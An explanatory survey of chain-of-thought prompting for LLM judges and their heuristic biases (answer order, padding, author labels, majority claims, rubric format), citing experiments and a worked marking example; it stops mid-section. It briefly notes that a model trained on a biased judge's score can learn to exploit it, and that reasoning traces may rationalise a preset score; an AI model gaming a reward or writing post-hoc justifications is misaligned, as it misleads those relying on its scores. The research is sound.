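# Chain-of-thought prompting against heuristic bias in language-model scoring, and its limits in specialised fields

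## What is a heuristic bias when a language model gives the score?

An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a text and returns a score for it, or receives two texts and names the better one. Researchers turned to such judges because human grading of open-ended writing is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, do not measure fluency, logic or originality. A well-known weakness of these judges is that their scores can change with features unrelated to the grading criteria, such as the length of an answer or the name of its supposed author. A common remedy is the chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt, which makes the model write intermediate reasoning before the score. Asking for the score alone is called direct scoring. Whether the remedy works depends on what counts as bias and how one measures it.

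### What the judge receives and returns

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the text under evaluation and, optionally, reference answers. The function returns a result and sometimes an explanation (here called a rationale) and suggestions for improvement. Only the result is required. For example, one prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) limits the output to "ONLY the score, an integer between 0 and 9".

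When a language-model judge's score serves as the reward for training another model, the trained model can learn to exploit any bias in that score. Judges also produce the scores on many benchmarks and grade exam answers.

A judge model can mark one text at a time, which is called pointwise scoring, or compare two texts, which is called pairwise scoring. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which established LLM judging for chatbots, describes drawbacks of both. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, while pointwise marks can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes. Exam grading is mostly pointwise because a student needs a mark that means something on its own.

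A rubric is the set of written criteria used for scoring. An analytic rubric scores each criterion separately. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, has a separate dimension for each step of the standard case solution (hypothesis, definition, application to the facts, result), and seven such dimensions account for 90 of the 100 points. A holistic rubric scores the work as a whole. On the Thai bar examination, the grader places an essay in one of eight tiers based on its final answer and the quality of its reasoning, then picks a score within that tier's range. Graders in both settings also receive a reference answer, which is a correct or model solution to compare against.

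### Bias, random error and honest disagreement

A language model's scoring has a heuristic bias when a feature that the scoring criteria do not count systematically affects the score. Whether an effect is a bias depends on the criteria, so a judge that marks down a rambling essay is not showing a heuristic bias if the rubric awards marks for concision.

Random error, unlike bias, shrinks when scores are averaged over many runs. It arises because a language model usually samples its output, so the same judge can give the same essay a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured random error and position bias separately for 15 judges by repeating some comparisons unchanged and by swapping the order of the answers. On the chatbot questions of MT-bench, GPT-4o gave practically the same verdict on every repetition (a stability of 1.00) but kept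 the same winner after a swap in only 76% of cases, a gap too large for sampling noise to explain.

Graders can disagree without being biased when the criteria leave a question open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 LLM judges graded the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. On one question, some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code, a case the official regulation doesn't cover. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Both readings are defensible, so neither is a bias in the sense used here. But 22 of the 26 LLM judges scored in or near the majority's range and none reproduced the stricter reading, so close agreement among LLM judges can hide a disagreement among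 experts.

### The surface cues

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) collects twelve biases in a test suite named CALM, and later work has added more. Position bias appears when a judge picks an answer because it comes first or last in the prompt. Length bias appears when padding changes an answer's score without adding content. Fluency can also earn credit, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that judges reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. Keyword overlap, which is not among CALM's twelve, is the risk that an answer scores higher for repeating terms from the question or the reference answer without using them correctly, an obvious shortcut in grading student work. An author label biases the score when the same answer does better under a famous model's name than under an obscure one's. Majority opinion biases the score when a sentence such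 as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better" influences the judge. The format of the rubric or score scale can also shift a mark even when the standard it describes is unchanged.

These effects vary in strength and direction. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran nine of CALM's tests on two judge models from 2024 and five from 2026, all of which wrote a short explanation before the verdict. Swapping the answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the two older models, and at most 6 for any of the newer ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, whereas the 2026 models penalised them. The newer models reacted to emotional tone and invented citations at least as strongly as the older ones. A published list of biases is therefore useful for choosing what to test, but it is a poor predictor of how a particular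 model will behave.

### The swap test

Researchers can test for a bias by changing only the irrelevant feature, running the judge again, and counting the verdicts that change. The share of verdicts that stay the same is the judge's consistency.

To test for position bias, a tester shows the judge the same two answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues did this with three judges, using pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 wrote to each MT-bench question. GPT-4 gave the same result both times in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in 23.8%, with Claude-v1 favouring the first answer in 75.0%. The test was harsh because even people could not always tell the answers apart. Shi and colleagues found that judges are more consistent when the answers differ more in quality.

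Labels and majority claims are the easiest cues to isolate. The tester adds a fixed phrase to the prompt and, as *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) notes, the answer stays identical. Length and tone are harder to isolate because someone, usually another language model, has to rewrite the answer, which may also change its quality. Human raters saw no measurable change in quality in the rewrites used in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. Lukassen and colleagues warn that an emotional rewrite in their own data may also affect clarity, so part of the apparent tone bias could be a fair response to less clear text.

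Testers also correct for chance. If 25 of 100 verdicts change when a cue is present, but 4 of 100 change when the tester sends the original prompt again, the cue accounts for about 21 of the changes. The placement of the cue also matters, because a judge that marks down answers with citations will look robust, or even unusually accurate, if the tester attaches fake citations only to the worse answer.

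### When the rubric itself is the cue

Pointwise scoring looked safer for a time because it has no second answer to swap. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept the graded response the same and changed other parts of the prompt. Their baseline listed the score descriptions from 1 to 5, used ordinary numerals and contained no reference answer. They then reversed or shuffled the descriptions, replaced the numerals with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer with a stated score. In every condition, they asked the model to write feedback before giving the score. The table gives the percentage of scores that differed from the baseline on the 2,780 responses in BiGGen Bench.

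| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions from 5 to 1 | 24 | 24 | 29 | 46 | 31 |
| Descriptions in random order | 23 | 31 | 26 | 35 | 28 |
| Letter grades | 18 | 20 | 25 | 31 | 25 |
| Roman numerals | 17 | 20 | 29 | 33 | 22 |
| Reference answer with full marks | 46 | 39 | 38 | 36 | 35 |

Most of the changes were small. When GPT-4o changed a score after the reversal, the score moved by about 1.2 points on average. Some of these flips may also be noise. Li and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible, but they did not subtract the flips that would occur if the same prompt were simply run again. In the last row, a changed score may be a correction, because a reference answer gives the judge new information. However, references worth 1 to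 4 points biased several judges, whose scores moved towards the number attached to the reference.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, explain the order effect by treating the rubric as a multiple-choice question. They rotated the score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge unaffected by position would choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to choose the first. The order of the criteria also affected scores, in the most extreme case shifting the average on one criterion by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. When the judge scored several answers to the same prompt, rotating the descriptions instead of using the usual fixed order changed the top-ranked answer on 15 to 41%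 of prompts, so training that rewards the top-ranked answer would reinforce a different answer on those prompts.

### Agreement with human scorers

Consistency measures how closely a judge's verdicts match its own, while agreement measures how closely they match those of human scorers. The simplest measure of agreement is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human verdict or a known right answer.

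Raw agreement with a human scorer overstates an LLM judge's ability when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a human examiner passes 90 of 100 essays and the judge passes all 100. They agree on 90 essays, even though the judge has not separated passing essays from failing ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each scorer assigned verdicts at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, p_e is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as p_o, so kappa is 0. The correction can be large in practice. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) reports raw agreement with human raters of up to 79%, but kappas between 0.34 and 0.44.

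Plain kappa treats every miss alike, which suits pass or fail but not a scale. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each miss by the square of its distance. Take ten essays with invented scores from 1 to 5:

| Scorer | Scores for the ten essays |
| --- | --- |
| Human | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Judge A | 1, 2, 2, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 4 |
| Judge B | 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, 3, 4, 2, 5, 1 |

Each judge matches the human score on six of the ten essays. Chance agreement is 0.2, so plain kappa is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5 for both. On the other four essays, Judge A is off by one point each time and Judge B by two or four. The average squared error across all ten essays is 0.4 for A and 4.0 for B, and randomly assigning the same scores would give 4.0 for either judge. Quadratic weighted kappa is one minus the ratio of the observed squared error to the squared error expected by chance, so it is 0.90 for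 A and 0 for B.

The weighted figure can therefore be high even when many scores don't match exactly. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using a five-level scale agreed exactly with a panel of experts only 66.7% of the time, but its weighted figure was 0.84 because nearly all its misses were by one level. Correlation can hide even more disagreement because it ignores a constant shift in scores. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the example of a judge that consistently scores too low and has a correlation of 0.95 with human scorers but a kappa of only 0.45.

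All these measures depend on whose scores are used as the standard. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases and with the majority of experts in 51%.

### Consistent and wrong

In a hypothetical test, two judges compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and see every pair in both orders. The first judge always picks the longer answer, which is correct in 55 pairs. Its verdict never changes with the order, so its consistency is 100%, and its accuracy is 55%. The second judge assesses content but wavers on hard cases. It gives the same verdict in both orders for 80 pairs and is correct on 76 of them. It reverses its verdict on the other 20, so it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its consistency is 80%, and its accuracy is 86% (172 of 200 verdicts).

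The swap test would rank these two judges in the wrong order, and only a test that altered length would reveal the first judge's bias. Zheng and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

A change that shifts many scores can also bring them closer to human scores. In the rubric-format experiments, the full-mark reference answer changed 46% of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, more than any other alteration. Li and colleagues found that judges with such a reference agreed better with the human scorers than judges without one.

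## How does a prompt make the model reason before it scores?

Suppose a biology test asks why bread dough rises. According to the reference answer, yeast ferments sugar in the dough, the fermentation releases carbon dioxide, and the gas makes the dough expand. One student writes: "The dough expands, which releases carbon dioxide, and the carbon dioxide makes the yeast ferment the sugar." The rubric gives 3 marks for a correct explanation, 2 for a correct explanation with a step missing, 1 for relevant facts without a correct explanation, and 0 for nothing relevant. The student's answer deserves 1 mark because it includes all the key terms but reverses the order of cause and effect.

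A judge that relies on keyword overlap will give the student's answer a 3, and may do so on every run. A chain-of-thought prompt is meant to make the mark depend on what the student claims, not only on vocabulary.

### From maths problems to marking

The technique comes from work on arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight worked examples before each new maths problem. Each example had a question, hand-written solution steps and an answer, and the model followed the pattern by writing steps before its own answer. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the largest GPT and PaLM models solved more than twice as many problems as they did when the examples gave only answers. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse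 than with answer-only examples. Even the large models gained little or did worse on the easiest problems, which take a single step.

A prompt can make a model reason without worked examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the accuracy of an InstructGPT model on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. They called the model once to generate the reasoning. They then called it again with the question, the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to extract the result. But adding "Let's think step by step" lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%.

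Researchers carried both methods over to scoring. The shortest version adds the phrase to an ordinary marking prompt:

> Mark the answer from 0 to 3 using the rubric. Let's think step by step, then give the mark on the last line.

Adding a chain-of-thought (CoT) phrase to the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will reason before it scores. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes a rating task in which GPT-4, given the phrase, sometimes wrote no reasoning or put it after the score. Explicitly telling GPT-4 to give its reasons first fixed the order, but its ratings still matched people's less well than they did without the CoT prompt.

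A prompt can also include an answer that a human examiner has already marked, together with the examiner's reasoning:

> Example answer: "Yeast makes gas, so the dough gets bigger." Reasoning: The causes and effects are in the right order, but the answer leaves out the sugar. Mark: 2. Now mark the next answer in the same way.

In *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*, Stahl, Nehring and colleagues (2024) took examples of this kind from the guidelines for human raters of school essays. When they used only one example, they chose an essay with a medium score.

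In the third variant, the model writes the marking procedure itself. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, gave a model the task description and the criteria, followed by the line "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continued with a numbered list. They then added that list to the prompt for every text. For the dough question, the result might look like this:

> Evaluation steps: 1. Identify the causes and effects in the reference answer. 2. Check whether the student links them in the same direction. 3. Assign a mark from 0 to 3. Mark (score only):

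In G-Eval, the model writes the evaluation steps from the criteria alone, before it receives any text to score. Liu and colleagues call these steps a chain of thought, but the last line of the scoring prompt leaves room only for a number, so the model writes nothing about the particular answer before scoring it. This makes G-Eval closer to direct scoring with longer instructions than to the other two variants.

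On a set of news summaries, the steps raised the average rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and human ratings only slightly, from 0.500 to 0.514. Chiang and Lee (2023) repeated the comparison with ChatGPT in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*. The steps improved the correlation for three qualities of a summary and worsened it for the fourth, fluency. On a second dataset, made up of chatbot replies, the steps made no significant difference for three qualities and lowered the correlation for the fourth. Chiang and Lee point out that such steps often just paraphrase the criteria.

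### Why reasons after the score come too late

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the prompt and everything it has written so far, and then picks one. The reasons it writes for a score can therefore affect that score only if they come first, because they are then part of the input from which the model computes it.

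With direct scoring, the model might output only "3" for the dough answer. If the prompt asks for a score and then an explanation, the model might output "3. The student correctly refers to yeast, sugar, fermentation and carbon dioxide." The explanation sounds reasonable, but the model wrote it after choosing the 3.

With the order reversed, the model might write, "The student says that carbon dioxide makes the yeast ferment. In the reference answer, the yeast produces the carbon dioxide, so the direction is wrong. Mark: 1." When the model reaches the mark, its input includes the words "the direction is wrong", and a 1 is by far the most likely continuation. But the model could also have written, "The answer covers yeast, sugar, fermentation and gas, so all the points are present. Mark: 3."

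A formula captures both possibilities:

p(score | text) = Σ_r p(r | text) × p(score | text, r)

Here "text" is the whole prompt, including the rubric and the student's answer, and r is a reasoning trace, the reasoning the model writes in one run. For every trace the model could write, the formula multiplies the probability of that trace by the probability of the score given that trace, then adds up the results. Direct scoring has no r, so the model scores the text without any written steps, and the score probabilities can be quite different.

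Suppose that the model detects the reversal in 70% of its traces for the dough answer and checks for keywords in the other 30%. It gives the correct mark of 1 with probability 0.9 after detecting the reversal and 0.1 after checking for keywords. The overall probability of a correct mark is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Each run samples only one r. A student whose answer happens to get a keyword trace will probably receive 3 marks with a coherent justification, and the output will not show that most other runs would have gone differently. A tester can reduce this risk by running the judge several times and taking the most common score. In the example, at least three of five runs give the correct mark about 78% of the time. This method, called self-consistency, raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1% in experiments by Kojima and colleagues.

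However, voting helps only if most traces lead to the right score. If 70% of them just checked for keywords, a single run would be right 34% of the time and the majority of five runs only 22%, because voting would reinforce the more common, biased result.

The formula also shows why a shortcut used in direct scoring fails after a trace. In direct scoring, a tester can often read the model's probability for each possible mark at the single position where the mark appears. G-Eval averages the marks, weighted by these probabilities: if the dough answer gets a 3 with probability 0.5, a 2 with 0.3 and a 1 with 0.2, its score is 2.3. After a trace, the same reading gives only p(score | text, r), the probabilities that follow from that one trace. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that had to fill in a reasoning field before a verdict field and concluded that the verdict token only repeats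 a decision already made in the reasoning. Estimating the probability across traces requires many runs.

### Tests of the order

In the first relevant control, in 2022, Wei and colleagues moved the worked reasoning in their examples to after the answer. The models then did about as well on maths problems as they did when the examples contained no reasoning. So for arithmetic, the reasoning has to come before the answer to help.

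The evidence for scoring is more mixed. Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT rate 1,600 news summaries using four prompts that differed only in the kind of output they requested. They averaged 20 runs for each rating and computed the correlation with human ratings. The table rounds their figures and adds an average. "Factual consistency" in this dataset means the summary agrees with the article.

| Output requested | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
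| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score only | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Free answer | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

Analysing first gave the highest average, but most of the improvement over score-only prompting also appeared when the explanation came after the score and so could not have affected it. Chiang and Lee found neither order significantly better overall. They guess that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. The free-answer row suggests a simpler explanation. ChatGPT mostly replied to that prompt with just a number, yet the number was usually better than under the "scores ONLY" instruction, so the restrictive instruction may be part of the reason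 score-only prompting did worse.

The results for the second dataset, of chatbot replies, are harder to use because they seem to contain a copying error. The figures for analysing first are identical under two methods of calculating the correlation, while the other rows change.

Testing a chain-of-thought prompt against a request for only a score mixes the effect of the reasoning with the effect of the wording. A better control is to request the same explanation after the score.

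Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, used that control on 25 sets of machine-written dialogues, each with at least one known problem such as repetition or contradiction. Four GPT models rated each set from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). With one version of the prompt, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 3.13 when it wrote only the score, 3.26 when it gave reasons after the score and 5.34 when it gave reasons first. This is consistent with reasons shaping the score only when they are written before it. The stated reasons were similar in both orders.

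By contrast, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 gave average scores of 7.69 with the score first, 7.54 with the reasons first, and 6.74 with no reasons, so asking for reasons made more difference than their position. The prompts also contained special rules, such as giving more weight to the number of problems than to their impact. Without these rules, most scores fell and the order mattered less. Reasoning first may therefore have helped the models apply such rules. Chen and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so the experiment can show that reasons-first scoring was harsher for most models, but not that it was more accurate.

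A more recent study, *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), compared the verdicts of models choosing between two answers before and after they wrote their responses. Three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12 to 49% of pairs. In these cases, a verdict forced from the first token usually favoured whichever answer came first in the prompt. Across 924 such pairs, swapping the answers reversed 89.7% of the forced verdicts but only 47.5% of the written ones. Yet in seven of ten conditions, the judges' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between first-token and written verdicts.

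### Why reasoning might improve a score

One proposed reason is extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so a judge that writes 200 tokens of analysis does far more processing before giving a mark than one that gives the mark immediately. The judge can also break the task into parts. To mark the dough answer, it has to extract the causal chains from the student's answer and the reference answer, compare their directions and look up the result in the rubric. Writing lets it do these steps one at a time and reuse the results.

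Extra tokens alone don't seem to be enough. Wei and colleagues also tested a prompt that made the model write a row of dots, roughly as long as the equation the problem required, before the answer. It performed about the same as the baseline, so the content of the steps matters.

Reasoning may also spread the model's attention across the criteria. A judge that writes a sentence about each criterion has those sentences in its input when it gives the score, whereas a direct score can rest on whichever feature stands out most. Quoting evidence could also help. If the judge copies out "the carbon dioxide makes the yeast ferment the sugar" just before the mark, the reversal of cause and effect is harder to overlook than if it had only listed matching terms. Some prompts require a judgement on each criterion or a quotation before the score.

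How much reasoning before scoring helps probably depends on the marking task. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which analysed more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets, found large gains mainly in maths and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, CoT and direct answers were almost equally accurate unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Unlike judging whether an essay is engaging, marking the dough answer is a favourable case, because comparing the direction of two causal chains is a small logic problem.

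### Why the score may be settled before the reasoning starts

The main reason for doubt is that a model may already strongly favour a score when it starts to write, and then produce reasons that support it. In terms of the formula, this can happen because nearly all the probable traces favour the initial score, or because the model gives that score regardless of the trace. In both cases, a CoT prompt adds an explanation but barely changes the score.

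Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether the final yes-or-no answers of five small models could be predicted before the reasoning began. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the answer from each model's internal activations at the last token before the reasoning. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.98 for every model on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction.

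The tasks with the most predictable answers also gained least from reasoning. With CoT, Gemma 2 9B went from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues also pushed the model's activations towards the opposite answer while it was writing. This often changed both the answer and the reasoning. In one case, the reasoning for the new answer included the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

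Reasoning can still change a model's early answer, though. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' own reasoning with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its correct answers on anachronisms. A model that initially leans towards 3 for the dough answer could still give a 1 if the trace states the reversal. The danger is that the initial lean makes such a trace less likely.

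Larger models show a similar divide between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' activations early in the reasoning when the questions tested easy recall. They found signs of genuine reasoning, however, on difficult multi-step science questions. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two smaller models after the first step of a GSM8K solution. The models could already give the right answer in fewer than 5% of the problems they would eventually solve.

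Probe results need cautious interpretation. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that a probe placed just before the model mentions a possible answer may detect the upcoming mention instead of the final choice, and that even a clear signal of the final answer doesn't establish when the model committed to it. These experiments also used questions with definite answers, not essays with a rubric. They make it plausible that a judge settles on a score early when surface features make it seem obvious, which is where a keyword bias would do harm, but they don't establish how often this happens in marking.

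### Models that already reason

A CoT prompt instructs the model to reason in its visible answer. A reasoning model writes a long trace before its answer because its developer trained it to, even if the prompt doesn't mention reasoning. OpenAI introduced this approach with o1 in 2024, using reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. Many models now offer reasoning as a setting. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys current models, OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from none to max. Qwen3 has a switch for its thinking mode, and *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) points out that this lets researchers compare the same model with and without it.

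A judge of this kind can still reason before scoring when the prompt says "give only the score", because the instruction restricts only the visible answer. A reasoning model could work through the dough answer for several hundred tokens, find the reversal and then print only "1". If the prompt requests the score first and an explanation second, the visible explanation comes too late to affect the score, but the trace comes early enough to do so. A researcher who wants a direct score has to switch the reasoning off.

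Adding a CoT prompt to a reasoning model has brought little benefit. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 198 difficult science questions, 25 times each, and told them either to answer directly or to think step by step. The CoT prompt improved average performance by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini Flash 2.5. Responses with the CoT prompt took 20 to 80% longer.

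Among the models without built-in reasoning, average gains ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5% for Gemini Flash 2.0. But the prompt also made some answers less stable. The share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly in all 25 runs fell by 17.2%. This fits the formula, since each run samples a new trace, and answers to easy questions have more room to get worse than to improve. Meincke and colleagues also noticed that many of these models reasoned briefly by default, so a baseline prompt that forbids reasoning can produce worse results than ordinary use.

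OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide for o3 and similar models, advises against CoT prompts because they are unnecessary and can reduce performance. For the newer GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and avoiding step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". The exact path sometimes matters in marking. An instruction such as "check the direction of every causal link" gives a reasoning model information about what the examiner wants, while "think step by step" adds nothing new. If the first instruction improves the mark for the dough answer, the improvement comes from a clearer rubric, not from extra reasoning.

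Advice conflicts on whether a prompt should ask for longer reasoning. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) reports that CoT prompts significantly lowered the performance of reasoning models on a range of cognitive psychology tasks. It still recommends telling recent models to "think hard", because they sometimes stop too soon when they choose their own effort. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) repeatedly prompted mid-sized reasoning models to wait and think further, and their accuracy rose at first and then fell. Spending the same number of tokens on several separate traces and taking a majority vote worked better.

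*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that only wastes tokens from reasoning that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. For example, a judge scoring the dough answer could find the reversal, then excuse it as clumsy wording and give the answer a 3.

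## Does reasoning first make scores less sensitive to order, length and labels?

A judge that works out what an answer claims should be harder to sway with padding, a famous name or a change of order. Researchers have tested this on the thinking modes of reasoning models and on CoT prompts for ordinary models, and neither removes the biases. Thinking modes usually make verdicts more consistent, especially when the judge can check the answer. CoT prompts have helped some judges and made others more biased.

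### Thinking on and off in the same model

The strongest favourable result comes from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as judges on RewardBench. This benchmark contains pairs of answers, one known to be better, in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (subtle or misleading comparisons), Safety and Reasoning (mostly maths and code). Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the prompt was the same with thinking on or off.

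Thinking raised accuracy by about ten percentage points at every model size. Averaged over the four categories, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 62.0% for the smallest model, from 67.6% to 77.9% for the middle one and from 79.1% to 89.7% for the largest. For the 4B model, thinking took 1.8 times as much computation as direct scoring. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead took about eight times as much and added only 4.5 points. But the 0.6B model was too weak for Chat Hard and Safety even with thinking. Its accuracy on both stayed below 50%, which is worse than guessing.

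For the bias tests, Jayarao and colleagues adapted the cues from *Justice or Prejudice?* and sampled 1,000 pairs. The table shows the 4B model's consistency as a percentage.

| Cue | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers swapped | 83.36 | 91.27 | 7.9 |
| "90% of people" prefer one answer | 86.55 | 91.77 | 5.2 |
| Author label, such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" | 91.20 | 93.24 | 2.0 |
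| Demographic label | 87.80 | 93.19 | 5.4 |
| Irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.19 | 93.76 | 4.6 |
| Worse answer padded | 73.86 | 83.48 | 9.6 |

Every average rose, most for length and order, but the gains were concentrated in the Reasoning category. Consistency after a swap rose there from 76.44% to 96.40%, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the average gain. On ordinary Chat pairs, it was 95.25% with and without reasoning first.

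Accuracy explains much of this pattern. A verdict that reverses after a swap is right in only one order, so a judge that is 96% accurate over both orders can reverse at most 8% of its verdicts. On Reasoning, thinking raised the 4B model's accuracy from 77.06% to 96.08%, so its verdicts had to become more consistent. A judge that has solved the problem can choose an answer without relying on the order. That is a real reduction in bias, but it is little evidence of what happens with essays or advice, where there is often no problem to solve.

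*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) describes a similar divide in individual cases. Reasoning improved verdicts when the judge had to check the steps of a calculation or program. It rarely changed verdicts on factual recall and short questions, and sometimes made them worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

The evidence is weakest for labels. Jayarao and colleagues write that thinking improved robustness throughout, but consistency fell in three of the 22 combinations of cue and category. With an author label, it fell from 85.68% to 83.69% on Chat Hard and from 97.74% to 96.94% on Chat. With a demographic label, it fell from 95.54% to 95.41% on Chat. These drops are small enough to be noise. But outside the Reasoning category, average consistency under author labels was 92.8% without thinking and 92.1% with it, so the experiment provides no evidence that thinking makes ordinary chat comparisons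 less sensitive to a famous name.

Two features of Jayarao and colleagues' design may exaggerate the benefit of thinking. They did not correct the consistency figures for chance, so part of the gain may be lower random error. They also padded only the worse answer, so a judge that penalises padding, as the judges in Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 study did, would look robust.

### Where a rubric did more than thinking

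Safety was the exception to the accuracy gains. Jayarao and colleagues also gave the models a rubric or worked examples with thinking switched off, and the two larger models were more accurate with either one than with thinking. The table gives accuracy on Safety.

| Model | Plain prompt | Rubric | Seven examples | Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 47.77 | 43.99 | 57.97 | 48.11 |
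| 1.7B | 71.59 | 84.46 | 79.80 | 71.69 |
| 4B | 84.19 | 95.34 | 91.69 | 87.70 |

The Safety rubrics define a correct refusal, penalise answers that hedge or amplify harmful content, and also penalise refusals of harmless requests. A judge can't work out such a policy by reasoning more about the two answers, because the policy is somebody's decision. Once the policy is in the prompt, applying it may take little reasoning. The smallest model did worse with the rubric than without it, perhaps because it couldn't follow the longer instructions, so the advantage did not hold across all sizes, contrary to what Jayarao and colleagues suggest.

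Their results include no condition with both thinking and a rubric, so they don't show whether thinking would have raised the 4B model above 95.34% or added nothing beyond the rubric. The missing condition is the one closest to exam marking, where the judge normally has a rubric.

### Reasoning models under pressure

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results. It compares the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family. It also compares Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70b, a version of that model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. GPT-4o served as a fifth judge. The models in each pair differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so these comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning less cleanly than turning it on and off in a single model would.

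The judge models compared pairs of answers from four datasets with human preferences, and answered ten-option exam questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology. The exam questions have definite answers, but picking one of ten options is closer to answering a question than to scoring someone else's answer.

Wang, Lou and colleagues first inserted a false claim that most people favoured the wrong answer. On one preference dataset, Emerton, R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%. They conclude that reasoning gives no protection against majority opinion, but comparing related models in their data gives a result more favourable to reasoning. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across the four preference datasets.

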